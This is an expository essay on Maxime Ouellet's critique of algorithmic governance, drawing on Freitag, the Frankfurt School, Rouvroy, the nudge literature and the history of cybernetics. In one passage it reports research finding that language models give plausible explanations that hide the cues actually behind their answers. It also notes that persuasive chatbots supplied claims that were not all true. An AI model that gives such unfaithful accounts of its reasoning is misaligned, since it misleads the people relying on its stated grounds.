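# Maxime Ouellet's critique of algorithmic governmentality and data-driven governance

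## Who Ouellet is and the social theory behind the argument

Maxime Ouellet is a communication scholar at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM) who argues that automated systems are taking over the role of language, public debate and law. On his account, people in modern societies decided together how they ought to live by arguing and passing laws, which they then obeyed or fought. Software now records what people do, finds patterns in the records and adjusts prices, alerts or search results accordingly, without anyone having to agree on a rule first. Ouellet calls this algorithmic governance. The Belgian legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy had already described much the same thing as "algorithmic governmentality".

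Ouellet argues that a population steered by algorithms gradually stops being a society. Many critics of the technology companies worry about privacy or opaque software, criticisms he considers necessary but shallow. His own argument depends on a particular theory of what a society is, which he takes from the Quebec sociologist Michel Freitag (1935–2009) and from the Frankfurt School, the group of German Marxist thinkers around Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse.

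Ouellet teaches at UQAM's École des médias. He belongs to CRICIS, an interuniversity centre for research on communication, information and society, and to GRISQ, a research group that studies information and surveillance in everyday life. In May 2025 GRISQ held a two-day conference in Montreal, *Plateformes, IA générative et régulation algorithmique* (2025), on the power of the big platform companies and generative AI over the media.

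Ouellet wrote about governance before he turned to algorithms. Martin and Ouellet (2010), in *La gouvernance des universités dans l’économie du savoir*, attacked the spread of corporate-style governance in universities and argued that the "knowledge economy" rests on the private appropriation of a public good. He co-wrote an article on Big Data in 2014 and published the book *La révolution culturelle du Capital* ("The Cultural Revolution of Capital") in 2016, along with shorter pieces in the Montreal magazine *Relations* in 2015 and 2020. Also in 2020, *Capitalisme cybernétique et gouvernance algorithmique à l’ère de l’Anthropocène* extended the argument to the ecological crisis. He develops the argument most fully in two long articles from 2021. *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence artificielle* sets out the concepts, and *La dialectique ou l’organisation*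 goes further into the philosophy and the economic history. His most recent piece, the review essay *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* (2024), disputes *Le Capital algorithmique*, a book by Jonathan Durand Folco and Jonathan Martineau.

### Three ways of keeping a society going

Freitag asked how a society persists while its members come and go. He distinguished three "modes of reproduction", each corresponding to a word in the title of the 1986 volume where he set them out, *Culture, pouvoir, contrôle* ("Culture, power, control"). Road traffic illustrates all three.

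In the cultural-symbolic mode, people share meanings through language and custom, and act on them without any legislator requiring it. For example, when two drivers meet at a narrow bridge, one flashes the headlights and the other waves and crosses. This rule is unwritten, and a stranger to the region has to learn it the way people learn a new word.

The political-institutional mode adds bodies that exist to make rules. For example, a parliament sets a speed limit for towns. The limit applies to everyone, a driver can contest a ticket in court, and voters who find it absurd can campaign to change it.

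In the decisional-operational mode, organisations manage situations directly. A traffic centre measures the flow of cars and retimes the lights every few minutes. A navigation company routes drivers down side streets to avoid a jam. These measures succeed if the cars move, and drivers don't have to know the reason for them or agree with it.

All three modes are at work on any city street, and a well-timed traffic light is harmless. Freitag was concerned with which mode holds society together. He thought contemporary societies were moving from the second to the third, and Ouellet adds that artificial intelligence, as built into today's information systems, is the clearest embodiment of the third.

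That move would remove mediation. A mediation is something shared, such as a language, a law or a parliament, that gives people's separate actions common meaning and direction. The flashed headlights and the speed limit are both mediations, whereas the retimed traffic light works without one. Freitag and Ouellet also hold that a society is a totality, a whole that exists through common norms and is more than the sum of its members' behaviour. In Ouellet's definition, the whole orients particular practices, and those practices in turn sustain the whole. This sounds circular, but the circle is harmless, as it is with language. A child can speak French only because French already exists, and French exists only because people go on speaking it.

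Language is also the basic mediation in this theory, on which the political institutions rest. Ouellet uses "language" to mean historical languages, each belonging to a particular society, and he denies that computer code is a language in this sense. A speaker can use French to explain French, but Ouellet writes that code cannot explain itself because it ultimately consists of numbers. As a technical claim this is doubtful, since programmers routinely write the compiler for a programming language in that same language. The more defensible point is that giving someone a reason for a rule, unlike running the rule, lets that person answer back.

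The same concern underlies the distinction between power and control, which Ouellet takes from Freitag. Ouellet defines power as the capacity to institute a universal norm, which then orients what particular people do, and control as the capacity to act on conduct immediately, with no political or legal step in between. A city council exercises power when it bans scooters from a park, while a rental company exercises control when it cuts the motor at the park gate. The company's customer cannot break the rule, even in protest. In this scheme power is preferable to control, because people can see a norm and dispute it. Locked gates are also a form of control, and they are very old, so the distinction alone does not show that anything has changed.

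### Why Freitag defends institutions that Marx distrusted

Freitag's preference for power over control puts him at odds with much left-wing thought. Marx, as Ouellet reads him, regarded political institutions and ideologies as forms of alienation, meaning things that people make and that then confront them as outside forces. He thought they all derived from the commodity. On this view, a state that declares worker and owner equal before the law helps to hide that the owner lives off the worker's labour. Freitag built on Marx's critique of capitalism but counted political institutions among the conditions of freedom.

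Freitag argues that modern law and capitalism both rely on abstraction, but with opposite effects on politics. In older communities a master gave orders to his own servants, whereas a modern law applies to everyone, which loosens that personal dependence. It also gives political institutions some distance from daily life, so people can examine how things are done, argue in public for changing them, and write the outcome into law. Capitalism's abstraction is economic value. The more exchange value coordinates what people do, the less they need shared meanings or joint decisions, and society tends to dissolve into a system that maintains itself without politics.

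Freitag describes the modern achievement as "the institutionalisation of the capacity to institutionalise". In a traditional society, people receive the rules of marriage or inheritance from their ancestors or their gods, and have no formal procedure for changing them. Modern societies also have institutions for making institutions, such as a legislature, an electoral law and a procedure for amending the constitution. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction in 1961 between rules of conduct and the "rules of change" by which a community alters them. Ouellet goes much further than Hart, holding that the category of "society" itself belongs to the modern world because it depends on people's capacity to produce their own institutions. On this view, people who lost that capacity would lose society itself as well as a form of government.

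Ouellet's account calls for caution for two reasons. First, he reads Marx as seeing all political institutions as alienation, which is hard to reconcile with the historical Marx, who hailed the British law limiting factory work to ten hours a day as a victory for the working class. Second, Ouellet presents modern politics as an ideal type, a deliberately purified model. He grants that the modern world also rested on a narrowly individualist idea of freedom and an ambition to control nature and social life through technology. Real parliaments also excluded women and the poor for much of their history, so comparing the ideal type of law with the actual conduct of Google or Facebook gives law an unfair advantage.

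### What Ouellet takes from the Frankfurt School

The first thing Ouellet takes from the Frankfurt School is a method, immanent critique, which means judging a society by the ideals it professes rather than by outside standards. If a government promises equality before the law while its welfare office ranks claimants by a score that no claimant can see or dispute, a critic can object by appealing to that promise, without a moral theory of her own. Immanent critique also involves showing which social arrangements produced ideas that seem natural and timeless. Ouellet does this with communication, command, control and information, the central categories of cybernetics. Cybernetics is the mid-twentieth-century science of steering machines, organisms and organisations through information and feedback.

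Much of Ouellet's alarm comes from the fact that immanent critique requires a gap between what a society professes and what it does. A system that derives its norms from recorded behaviour closes that gap, because the norm follows the behaviour, and the critic then has no promise to hold anyone to. Ouellet therefore ends by warning that the change could eventually make critical theory itself impossible.

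He also adopts the critique of instrumental reason. Horkheimer and Adorno argued in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) that modern reason had been reduced to finding efficient means without examining the ends. They called the resulting society the "administered world", in which public and corporate bureaucracies organise life down to its details. The 2014 article applied that expression to Big Data. In 2021 Ouellet made a similar charge against the social sciences, writing that they had dropped their normative questions and become a tool for what Freitag called the "technocratic management of the social", fitting individuals into a system over which they have no control. He found it ironic that the technocrats are becoming obsolete too, as data mining, sentiment analysis and opinion mining automate social scientists' own methods.

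The argument's link between administration and language comes from Marcuse. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he described a "functional language" that has lost the critical and oppositional elements of reason. In one of his examples, taken from research at an American factory, a worker complained that the piece rates were too low. The researchers interviewed him, learned that his wife was in hospital, and recorded that his earnings did not cover his present bills. This turned a claim about what workers in general ought to be paid into one employee's personal difficulty, which a manager could handle.

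Ouellet says that the algorithm corresponds to functional language, but his definition of an algorithm is too broad to support this. He defines it as a finite series of rules, applied in a fixed order to any data, which yields a result in a finite number of steps. Long division fits that definition but doesn't silence anyone. Marcuse's factory example suggests a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that the harm comes when an institution substitutes a procedure for an argument about what people are owed. Ouellet also draws the comparison while discussing older, rule-based AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. The systems he holds responsible for algorithmic governance learn statistically from data, so he needs a separate argument for them.

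### Where he leaves Adorno

Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, taught that the basic categories of human thought express social solidarity. Horkheimer and Adorno replied that these categories attest to "the inextricable unity of society and domination". Ouellet quotes this reply and accepts much of it. He also accepts Adorno's defence of the concept of society as a totality, in which no social fact can be understood in isolation. A wage, for instance, makes sense only in relation to money, contracts and property law.

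But Ouellet thinks Adorno's thought ran into dead ends, and that the way past them is to see society as a source of norms as well as a set of functions that fit together. These norms arise within social life but go beyond its present state. For example, unequal societies wrote promises of equality into their constitutions, and excluded groups have used those promises to challenge those societies ever since.

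The rest of the argument depends on this correction. If society were nothing but domination, algorithmic governance would only replace one form of domination with another, and there would be little reason to regret the decline of law. Jürgen Habermas, of the Frankfurt School's second generation, raised a related objection in the 1980s, arguing that critics who find domination in all reason undercut their own criticism. Habermas looked for norms in what any speakers must presuppose when they try to reach agreement, whereas Ouellet, following Freitag, finds them in particular languages and institutions, which makes them much easier to destroy.

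Other scholars deny that there is any such whole to defend. Bruno Latour and Michel Callon, who developed actor-network theory, explain social order by tracing the ties between particular people and objects, and they dismiss "society" as an abstraction that nobody can observe. Latour proposed "society does not exist" as the slogan for a new school of thought. Ouellet likens this to Margaret Thatcher's claim that there is no such thing as society. He asks how anyone can criticise algorithmic governance while sharing its premises, since the software also represents only individuals and their connections. This is a good question for Latour's followers, but it shows only that Ouellet's kind of criticism needs society to be a totality. It doesn't settle whether any society is one. Freitag's description fits a people with one language and one parliament fairly closely, but it is harder to apply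 to Canada, which has two official languages and a long quarrel over whether Quebec is a society of its own.

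## How statistical steering takes the place of law and debate

Ouellet takes his description of algorithmic steering largely from Antoinette Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns. In *Le nouveau pouvoir statistique* (2010), they argued that mass data collection mattered more as a new way of governing than as a threat to privacy. In *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), they divided this way of governing into three steps that run together in practice.

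In the first step, organisations collect data in bulk and keep it by default, often before anyone knows what it will be used for. They record a purchase, a journey or a typed word without most of its context. People rarely object, because each record seems trivial.

Next, software searches the records for correlations. A traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis and tests it, whereas data mining produces hypotheses from the data. For example, a bank might find that people who apply for loans at three in the morning default more often, and it could use this finding without knowing why.

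In the third step, the organisation matches individuals to profiles and acts on what they are likely to do. It can refuse a loan, raise a premium, or rearrange people's surroundings so that an unwanted act becomes unlikely. Rouvroy and Berns stress that people can usually see the facts about themselves but not the profile the organisation applies to them.

The results then return to the first step as new data. A wrong prediction doesn't discredit the system, because its operators use the error to refine the model. When the aim is to catch every fraudster or terrorist, they don't even count false alarms as failures.

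Rouvroy and Berns illustrate the process with an airline ticket from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller sees a fare of €180, looks elsewhere, and returns half an hour later to find it has risen to €230, because the airline has classed her as a captive customer. The rise alarms her, and she buys the ticket. The example shows the mechanism clearly but is weak evidence that airlines do this. In *Crying Wolf?*, Vissers and colleagues (2014) tracked fares at 25 airlines for three weeks and found no systematic price discrimination of this kind.

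Ouellet quotes Rouvroy's 2012 definition of algorithmic governmentality as a mode of government that relies on raw data, signals that have no meaning by themselves but can be counted. It arranges in advance what people are able to do, instead of regulating their conduct. It reaches them through alerts that provoke reflexes, and makes no appeal to their "capacities of understanding and will". Law depends on those capacities, because a statute presupposes someone who can read it and decide whether to obey. Rouvroy (2014) added in an interview that algorithmic governmentality also differs from discipline, as in a barracks or a school, because it doesn't train people to meet a common norm.

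### Why Ouellet prefers "governance"

"Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's word for the many ways, inside and outside the state, of directing people's behavior. Ouellet keeps Rouvroy's definition but changes the name. In one of the 2021 articles, he introduces her words as a description of "algorithmic governance".

Ouellet prefers "governance" to Foucault's "governmentality" for two reasons. He finds Foucault's term ambiguous, partly because Foucault seems to have been drawn to neoliberalism. "Governance" also shows the link with cybernetics, whose name comes from *kubernêtes*, the Greek for a helmsman. Neither reason is very strong, because "government" and "governmentality" go back to the same Greek root, and Foucault's political sympathies don't affect whether his concept fits the facts.

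Ouellet makes a stronger case that this change has occurred when he contrasts government, which draws its legitimacy from law, with governance, which belongs to corporate management. He relies on the French legal scholar Alain Supiot, who uses "governance by numbers" to mean rule by measured targets and indicators instead of rule by law. For example, a health ministry may tell hospitals to deal with 95% of emergency patients within four hours. Managers and nurses then organise their work around that target, and patients it doesn't cover sometimes get worse care.

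Under governance by numbers, people still have to know the target and adopt it. Ouellet thinks digital technology automates this. An online shop can adjust what each customer sees without announcing a target, and the customer can serve the shop's aims without adopting them.

### From language to nudges

Ouellet's own argument is about a series of substitutions, beginning with language. He compares what platforms do to speech with what Marx thought capitalism did to labour. A carpenter and a nurse do different things, but the labour market treats both as quantities of working time. Platforms likewise turn a joke, an insult and a news report into quantities of attention. Ouellet concludes that circulation is replacing truth as the standard of public speech, and that repetition is replacing argument.

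This is plausible for a social media feed that ranks posts by how many people react to them, but it is much weaker as a general claim. A French sentence stored on a server as numbers is still a French sentence, and its readers can still dispute it. People also now give software instructions in ordinary French and get answers in French, which was not yet common when Ouellet wrote in 2021. The software still runs on code, but one can no longer assume that whatever runs on code is closed to discussion.

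Ouellet (2020), in *L'Internet des objets*, describes how sensors in refrigerators, thermostats and wristbands turn everyday conduct into data for analysis. One of his examples is the smart meters and thermostats of Hydro-Québec, Quebec's publicly owned electricity company. He objects that these devices act on an effect, how households behave, and leave alone its cause, an economy that requires unlimited growth.

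The objection is part of a wider claim that correlation is replacing the search for causes. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l’art de ne pas changer le monde*, Rouvroy (2016) shows why this would matter. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, hiring software that learns from past records will tend to recommend men. An employer who ignores why men hold those jobs will treat the result of old prejudices as an objective measure of performance. In her view, justice requires examining the conditions that produced the facts and changing those conditions if they are unfair.

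Taken literally, however, the claim about causes is wrong. Anyone who wants to change behaviour has to know what will change it, and correlation often gives the wrong answer. People carry umbrellas when it rains, for example, but taking the umbrellas away wouldn't stop the rain. Internet companies therefore run enormous numbers of randomised experiments, showing one version of a page to some users and another to the rest, to find out what causes people to click. Ouellet can fairly say that these companies study only the causes they can use. A shop may learn which discount makes a customer buy, for instance, without looking into why she is in debt.

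Governance also changes how norms are set. A legislature sets a rule beforehand and then compares conduct with it. Under governance, the task is to "infer the norm" from the measurement of facts, as Supiot writes in a passage Ouellet quotes. Rouvroy's 2014 interview helps explain the difference. Official statistics also measure facts, but they rest on negotiated conventions, such as who counts as unemployed, which a trade union can challenge. Data mining generates whatever categories serve the purpose at hand, often without giving the public a chance to object.

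Finally, nudges replace rules. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word, steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything. For example, a canteen puts fruit at eye level, or a website makes one button larger than another. Thaler and Sunstein call the approach "libertarian paternalism". Ouellet calls it soft manipulation, because the designer of a nudge does not need to persuade anyone.

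Some nudges don't fit that description. A calorie label gives people information and leaves them to think about it. A nudge can also result from public debate, as when several parliaments debated and enacted laws making organ donation the default.

### The gap between norm and fact

In the most important step of his argument, Ouellet writes that the aim of algorithmic governance is to produce a personalised norm, one that fits each individual immediately. Following Rouvroy, he infers that this makes it impossible to debate the gap between norm and fact, and so destroys the basis of politics.

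Immanent critique and ordinary politics both need this gap between norm and conduct, because people argue over which of the two should change. When a city promises every child a place at a decent school and some children don't get one, parents can point to the promise. If the city instead computes a suitable school for each child from the records of similar children, a poor child gets the school that poor children have usually attended, and the prediction comes true. Parents have no broken promise to point to, and because each family received a different recommendation, they may not notice that they share a grievance. Rouvroy makes a similar point about shoppers, who each face an offer adapted to them alone and so lose the chance to resist together.

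This describes a real danger, but the inference fails as it stands. Nobody can decide what to do from a prediction alone. Before sending a child elsewhere because she will probably struggle at a particular school, someone has to decide whether the system is meant to raise marks, lower costs or reduce segregation. That aim is a norm, chosen before the computation began. Rouvroy and Berns themselves acknowledge that such systems depend on their designers' intentions. The gap between norm and fact therefore still exists for the people who set the aim and measure the results against it, but everyone else may be unable to see it. That is a serious loss for democratic politics, which a law requiring the city to publish the aim could partly repair.

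### An illustration: the speed limit and the insurance score

A legal speed limit and a car insurer's driving score can both make people slow down. In the invented comparison below, the insurer computes the score from an app that records speed, braking and time of day.

| | Legal speed limit | Insurer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the norm? | A legislature or council, before anyone drives | The insurer, using past drivers' records and claims |
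| Who knows it? | Everyone who can read the sign | The insurer; customers may see their score but not the full formula |
| Who can contest it? | Any accused driver in court, and any citizen in politics | Mainly the customer, through a complaint, a regulator or a lawsuit |
| What happens to a driver who disagrees? | She can campaign against the limit, or break it and defend herself in court | She pays more, changes how she drives, or looks for another insurer |

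A nurse who drives home from the hospital at two in the morning may pay a higher car insurance premium because night driving is associated with more accidents, even if she keeps to every speed limit. Driving at night is legal, so she has no charge to contest, and no public body decided that night workers should pay more to get home.

Insurance also shows what people lose when organisations price each person exactly. Policyholders share risks because nobody knows who will have the accident. Rouvroy and Berns observe that a premium that perfectly matched each person's risk would end this sharing and defeat the purpose of insurance. In her 2014 interview, Rouvroy describes a harsher case in which a life insurer uses data mining to identify and exclude victims of domestic violence. The exclusion might be actuarially correct, since these customers do run a higher risk, but it would still be unjust.

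But the example doesn't show that scores are replacing law. The nurse is still subject to the speed limit, and her app may well use that limit to decide what counts as speeding. Her insurer is still subject to contract law and to regulators. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union have been barred from charging men and women different premiums, although sex helps to predict accidents. That rule puts equality ahead of a sound correlation, which is the kind of choice Ouellet fears societies are losing the ability to make. Insurers also priced by age and neighbourhood long before machine learning. The score is a private form of control that operates within the law, and its influence depends on how far the law allows insurers to use it.

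### How well steering works

Ouellet's alarm also depends on whether these techniques change behaviour, and for nudges the evidence is weak. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the average nudged person ahead of about two thirds of people who were not nudged. Maier and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data to correct for journals' tendency to publish successes more readily than failures. They found an effect of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.14. At 0.04, the average nudged person would be ahead of about 52%.

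Effects vary a good deal around that average, so some nudges probably work. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of the publication bias by obtaining all the trials that two large American "nudge units" had run. Nudges in those trials raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. An effect of 1.4 points can be worthwhile for a government that writes to millions of people, but it is much weaker than the control of conduct that Ouellet describes.

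Most of these nudges were the same for everyone, but Ouellet is worried about steering that adapts to the individual. Two studies from 2025 come closer to testing this. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. Increasing or decreasing exposure to hostile political content for ten days shifted volunteers' feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested political persuasion by chatbots on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring messages to the individual increased their persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. The chatbots persuaded mostly by supplying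 many factual claims, not all of them true, so they relied on people's understanding rather than bypassing it.

These results count against the idea that personalised systems already steer people at will. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure, and they don't apply to decisions that don't depend on influencing anybody. A bank can refuse a loan on the basis of a profile whether or not the applicant responds to nudges. Ouellet's case is stronger for this kind of decision than for the manipulation of clicks.

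Jauréguiberry (2017), in *L'individu hypermoderne face aux big data*, offers the opposite hypothesis, that profiling may strengthen people's capacity for reflection. Someone who repeatedly sees herself described in purely numerical and utilitarian terms may recoil from the description, ask what she really values, and choose on ethical as well as practical grounds. A driver whose app praises her for avoiding night trips might decide that visiting her sick father matters more than the discount.

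Jauréguiberry offers this as a hypothesis, and it depends on people seeing their profiles. Rouvroy and Berns say that people usually don't see them, so the two positions are largely compatible. A fitness tracker that shows its owner every figure may prompt reflection, but a fraud score can't if it is hidden from the person it rates. Access to one's own profile is therefore more valuable than Ouellet allows when he treats transparency as a rather superficial reform.

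### Is machine learning "pure induction"?

Induction means drawing general conclusions from particular cases. Both of Ouellet's 2021 articles describe machine learning as a "purely inductive" model that supposedly needs no theories or hypotheses. He cites a 2008 essay in *Wired* in which the magazine's editor, Chris Anderson, announced the end of theory. Ouellet is partly reporting a boast, but he also says himself that algorithmic governance is a shift from testing hypotheses to "pure induction".

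No working system learns from data alone. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell pointed out in 1980 that a program with no prior assumptions cannot generalise. The next number after 2, 4 and 6 may be 8, but infinitely many other rules fit the same three numbers, so something besides the data has to favour one of them. Engineers supply much of this by choosing what to predict, which examples to use, how to count errors and how to structure the network. Many then train the model further on human judgements of its answers, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

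Rouvroy was more careful on this point. In a public discussion with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, published as *Le régime de vérité numérique* (Rouvroy and Stiegler, 2015), she described how data scientists sort and clean their supposedly raw data, and said she was caricaturing "a little" when she spoke of a move from deductive to purely inductive logic.

A mathematical result from 2026 makes it harder to maintain the caricature of AI as purely inductive. OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous claim about how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that the disproof passed verification in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows logically from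 earlier ones. The system's learning was still largely inductive, as a defender of Ouellet could point out, because it acquired its skill from examples. But human mathematicians learn from examples too, and the skill the system acquired was the ability to construct a deductive argument.

Ouellet also discusses the logical limits that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing discovered in the 1930s, but he overstates Turing's result. He writes that one can never determine whether a machine will stop. Turing proved only that no single procedure can determine this for every machine, and for many machines the answer is easy to find. These limits did not prevent the proofs of 2026.

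Ouellet's political worry doesn't depend on the claim about induction. A bank could use a model that can prove theorems and still send the applicant a one-line refusal. The model's reasoning helps her only if the bank has to state its grounds and listen to her reply. Even a written explanation may not be enough. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added misleading cues to questions and found that models often followed the cues but gave plausible explanations that didn't mention them.

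Better machine reasoning could increase the pressure to defer to it. Rouvroy described to Stiegler a judge who receives a computer's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend. If the judge releases someone the computer rated likely to reoffend and that person commits another crime, the judge bears the blame personally. Following the estimate is safer for the judge, and departing from it will be harder to justify as the machine becomes more accurate.

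## Where algorithmic governance comes from, and whether it is new

Ouellet traces algorithmic governance back to the middle of the twentieth century, decades before the founding of Google (1998) and Facebook (2004). He attributes it to a "triple revolution" (managerial, cybernetic and neoliberal) through which sovereignty has been passing from the state to the organisation. If he is right, the platforms adopted an existing way of governing.

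### The corporation and the Cold War

The managerial revolution replaced much of the market with planning inside large companies. In the capitalism Marx described, many owner-run firms competed on price and none could control the market. Shareholders own a modern corporation, but salaried managers run it and can decide months ahead what to make, what to charge and how to persuade people to buy. In his 2024 review essay, Ouellet draws on the American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, who argued in the 1960s that such companies could produce more than they could profitably sell. Advertising, planned obsolescence and military spending helped absorb the surplus.

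Ouellet concludes that marketers developed the techniques for watching consumers and capturing their attention soon after the Second World War, long before web companies used them. He is largely right, since credit bureaus and audience-measurement firms already kept extensive records on Americans in the 1950s. He also argues that early spending on AI and on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was driven by the need to absorb the economic surplus. This explanation is less convincing, because spending on bombers would have absorbed the surplus just as well.

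Cybernetics grew partly out of wartime research. The mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to build a device that predicted where an aircraft would fly next, so that a gun could aim ahead of it. He treated pilot, gunner and gun as parts of one loop, each adjusting to information about earlier errors. Ouellet argues that this way of thinking dissolved distinctions that modern thought had relied on, such as those between human and machine or between ends and means.

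Following the historian Steve Heims, Ouellet places the rise of cybernetics in an America frightened by the appeal of communism, and concludes that the field's purpose was to neutralise any radical change in society. Military money shaped the field, but the people in it did not share one aim. Wiener refused to do weapons research after the war and warned a union leader about automated factories. The Polish socialist Oskar Lange, who plays a large part in the next episode of Ouellet's history, later wrote a textbook of economic cybernetics.

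### Why an argument about socialism matters here

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that planners in a socialist economy could not work out what anything cost. If the state owns every steel mill and every factory that uses steel, nobody trades steel, and it has no market price. So the planners cannot tell whether a tonne of steel would do more good in a bridge or in tractors.

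Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. Suppose the board announces a price of 100 for a tonne of steel. Factory managers must treat this price as given and expand production until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. At 100, the factories ask for 12,000 tonnes and the mills offer 10,000. The board raises the price to 110, the factories economise, the mills produce more, and the board keeps adjusting the price until the two quantities match. Economists already used this procedure, called *tâtonnement* ("groping"), to explain how competitive markets reach their prices. Lange argued that a state could copy it without relying on private profit.

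Friedrich Hayek replied that the board would never have the information it needed. A foreman knows that an old furnace will fail if he pushes it, and a shipper knows of a half-empty barge. They may not be able to put this knowledge into figures, and it may be out of date before a report reaches the capital. In a market they act on it, and their buying and selling moves the price. In a 1945 article, Hayek gave the example of tin. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

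For Ouellet, this changed the picture of society as well as the theory of prices. The market came to be seen as an information processor that handles more information than any person or parliament could, and individuals as small processors responding to its signals. People who accept this picture have little reason to debate what their economy is for, because no assembly could know enough to decide. In this view, order emerges from millions of reactions, without a common norm agreed on beforehand. Ouellet sees the same pattern in algorithmic governance.

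The resemblance is real, but Hayek's argument against Lange also counts against the platforms. Uber's fare-setting is closer to Lange's planning board than to Hayek's market, because one company gathers the data, computes a price, announces it, and raises it if too few drivers respond.

Ouellet partly anticipates the problem by describing how later economists combined planning with Hayek's picture of the market as a computer, which engineers could then program. Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for his work on market design, expected computer code to embody more and more of a market's rules. But Ouellet's "neoliberalism" covers both Hayek's case against central planning and the companies that plan centrally, which makes it hard to say what would count as leaving neoliberalism behind.

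Ouellet's chronology also needs correcting. He writes that Hayek rebuilt economics on cybernetic premises, but Hayek's 1945 article appeared three years before Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Hayek used cybernetic ideas in later work, but he did not need them for his 1945 argument.

### Cybernetic capitalism

Ouellet treats Nixon's 1971 decision to end the dollar's convertibility into gold as the founding act of the neoliberal revolution. Governments lost a means of controlling their currencies, and computerised financial markets took over much of that task. Traders increasingly used derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. For instance, an importer can pay today for the right to buy dollars at a fixed rate in six months.

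Economists were also redefining the corporation as a bundle of contracts between individuals. Ouellet connects this with Thatcher's claim that society does not exist, arguing that if the corporation is a legal fiction too, critics have nothing to criticise.

Ouellet calls the resulting economy "cybernetic capitalism". Companies in it use information systems to turn expected future income into assets they can trade now, and they do the same with friendships, moods and opinions. He compares a user's profile to a derivative. A platform builds the profile from fragments of many other people's behaviour, much as a bank can build a security from fragments of many loans. Someone who looks up running shoes and knee pain will see advertisements based on what earlier users with the same searches later bought. The comparison helps explain why a profile can be worth money even if it describes the person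 badly.

However, Ouellet exaggerates the role of computers in the change. He writes that the Black–Scholes model, a standard way of pricing options, would have been impossible without powerful machines and enormous amounts of data. The basic formula needs only five numbers, and traders in the 1970s could compute it on a pocket calculator.

### Two kinds of AI and two kinds of company

Ouellet extends his history to AI. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of symbolic AI, the older, rule-based kind, was also among the most influential theorists of management. Simon held that people in large organisations have "bounded rationality", meaning they can't gather or process everything relevant to a decision, so organisations divide decisions into manageable parts.

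The expert systems of the 1980s applied the same method to professional work. A programmer would interview a loan officer and write down her rules, such as approving applicants who had held a job for two years and owed less than a third of their income. Ouellet compares this with Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which broke manual work into separate movements so that managers could control it. In his account, symbolic AI corresponds to the hierarchical corporation of the postwar decades.

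Writing rules by hand took a lot of work, and programmers had to revise them whenever circumstances changed. So in the late 1980s researchers returned to neural networks, which adjust themselves to fit examples. Ouellet pairs this tradition with the platform, which coordinates drivers, sellers or viewers through the data they produce and has much less need for a chain of command.

The match is suggestive, but the dates fit poorly. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published their model of neural networks in 1943, and the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early learning network, in the late 1950s, when the corporate pyramid was at its height. Ouellet himself explains the delay more simply, saying that neural networks lacked enough data and computing power until the 1990s. Armies and hospitals now use them without having become platforms. Ouellet could reply that many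 older companies have reorganised on the platform model, and he names Siemens and John Deere.

Ouellet's account of where these ideas came from also has gaps. He writes that Simon took bounded rationality from Hayek, but Simon traced his interest in the subject to his 1935 study of how Milwaukee officials ran the city's playgrounds. Ouellet also says that Simon wanted AI to embody the idealised rationality of the entrepreneur in economics textbooks, but bounded rationality was an attack on that ideal. He is more convincing when he contrasts the conclusions the two men drew. Both thought that nobody could know everything relevant to an economic decision. Hayek concluded that markets should coordinate people, while Simon concluded that organisations could still plan with help from computers.

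Ouellet names Hayek as one of Rosenblatt's main inspirations, but his source is a book by the physicist Pablo Jensen, and he cites nothing by Rosenblatt. The link is plausible because Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952) described perception as classification by a network of connections in the brain. But Rosenblatt's use of that book would show only that he found Hayek's psychology useful, not that a perceptron embodies Hayek's view of markets, just as Wiener's mathematics of prediction has uses other than aiming guns.

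Parallels of this kind establish resemblance, but to show cause, a historian would need grant applications, design papers or correspondence showing that a business need altered what engineers built. Ouellet does identify one causal connection. The platform companies owned the data that neural networks required, and they financed leading researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton at Google and Yann LeCun at Facebook. That helps explain why neural networks prospered, but it doesn't establish Ouellet's stronger claim, in Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), that AI is a "specifically capitalist" technology.

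### The case for a new stage

Jonathan Durand Folco of Saint Paul University in Ottawa and Jonathan Martineau of Concordia University in Montreal wrote the article that follows Ouellet's in the same issue. They share much of his hostility to the platforms but disagree with him about the history. In their view, capitalism entered a new stage after the financial crisis of 2007–08.

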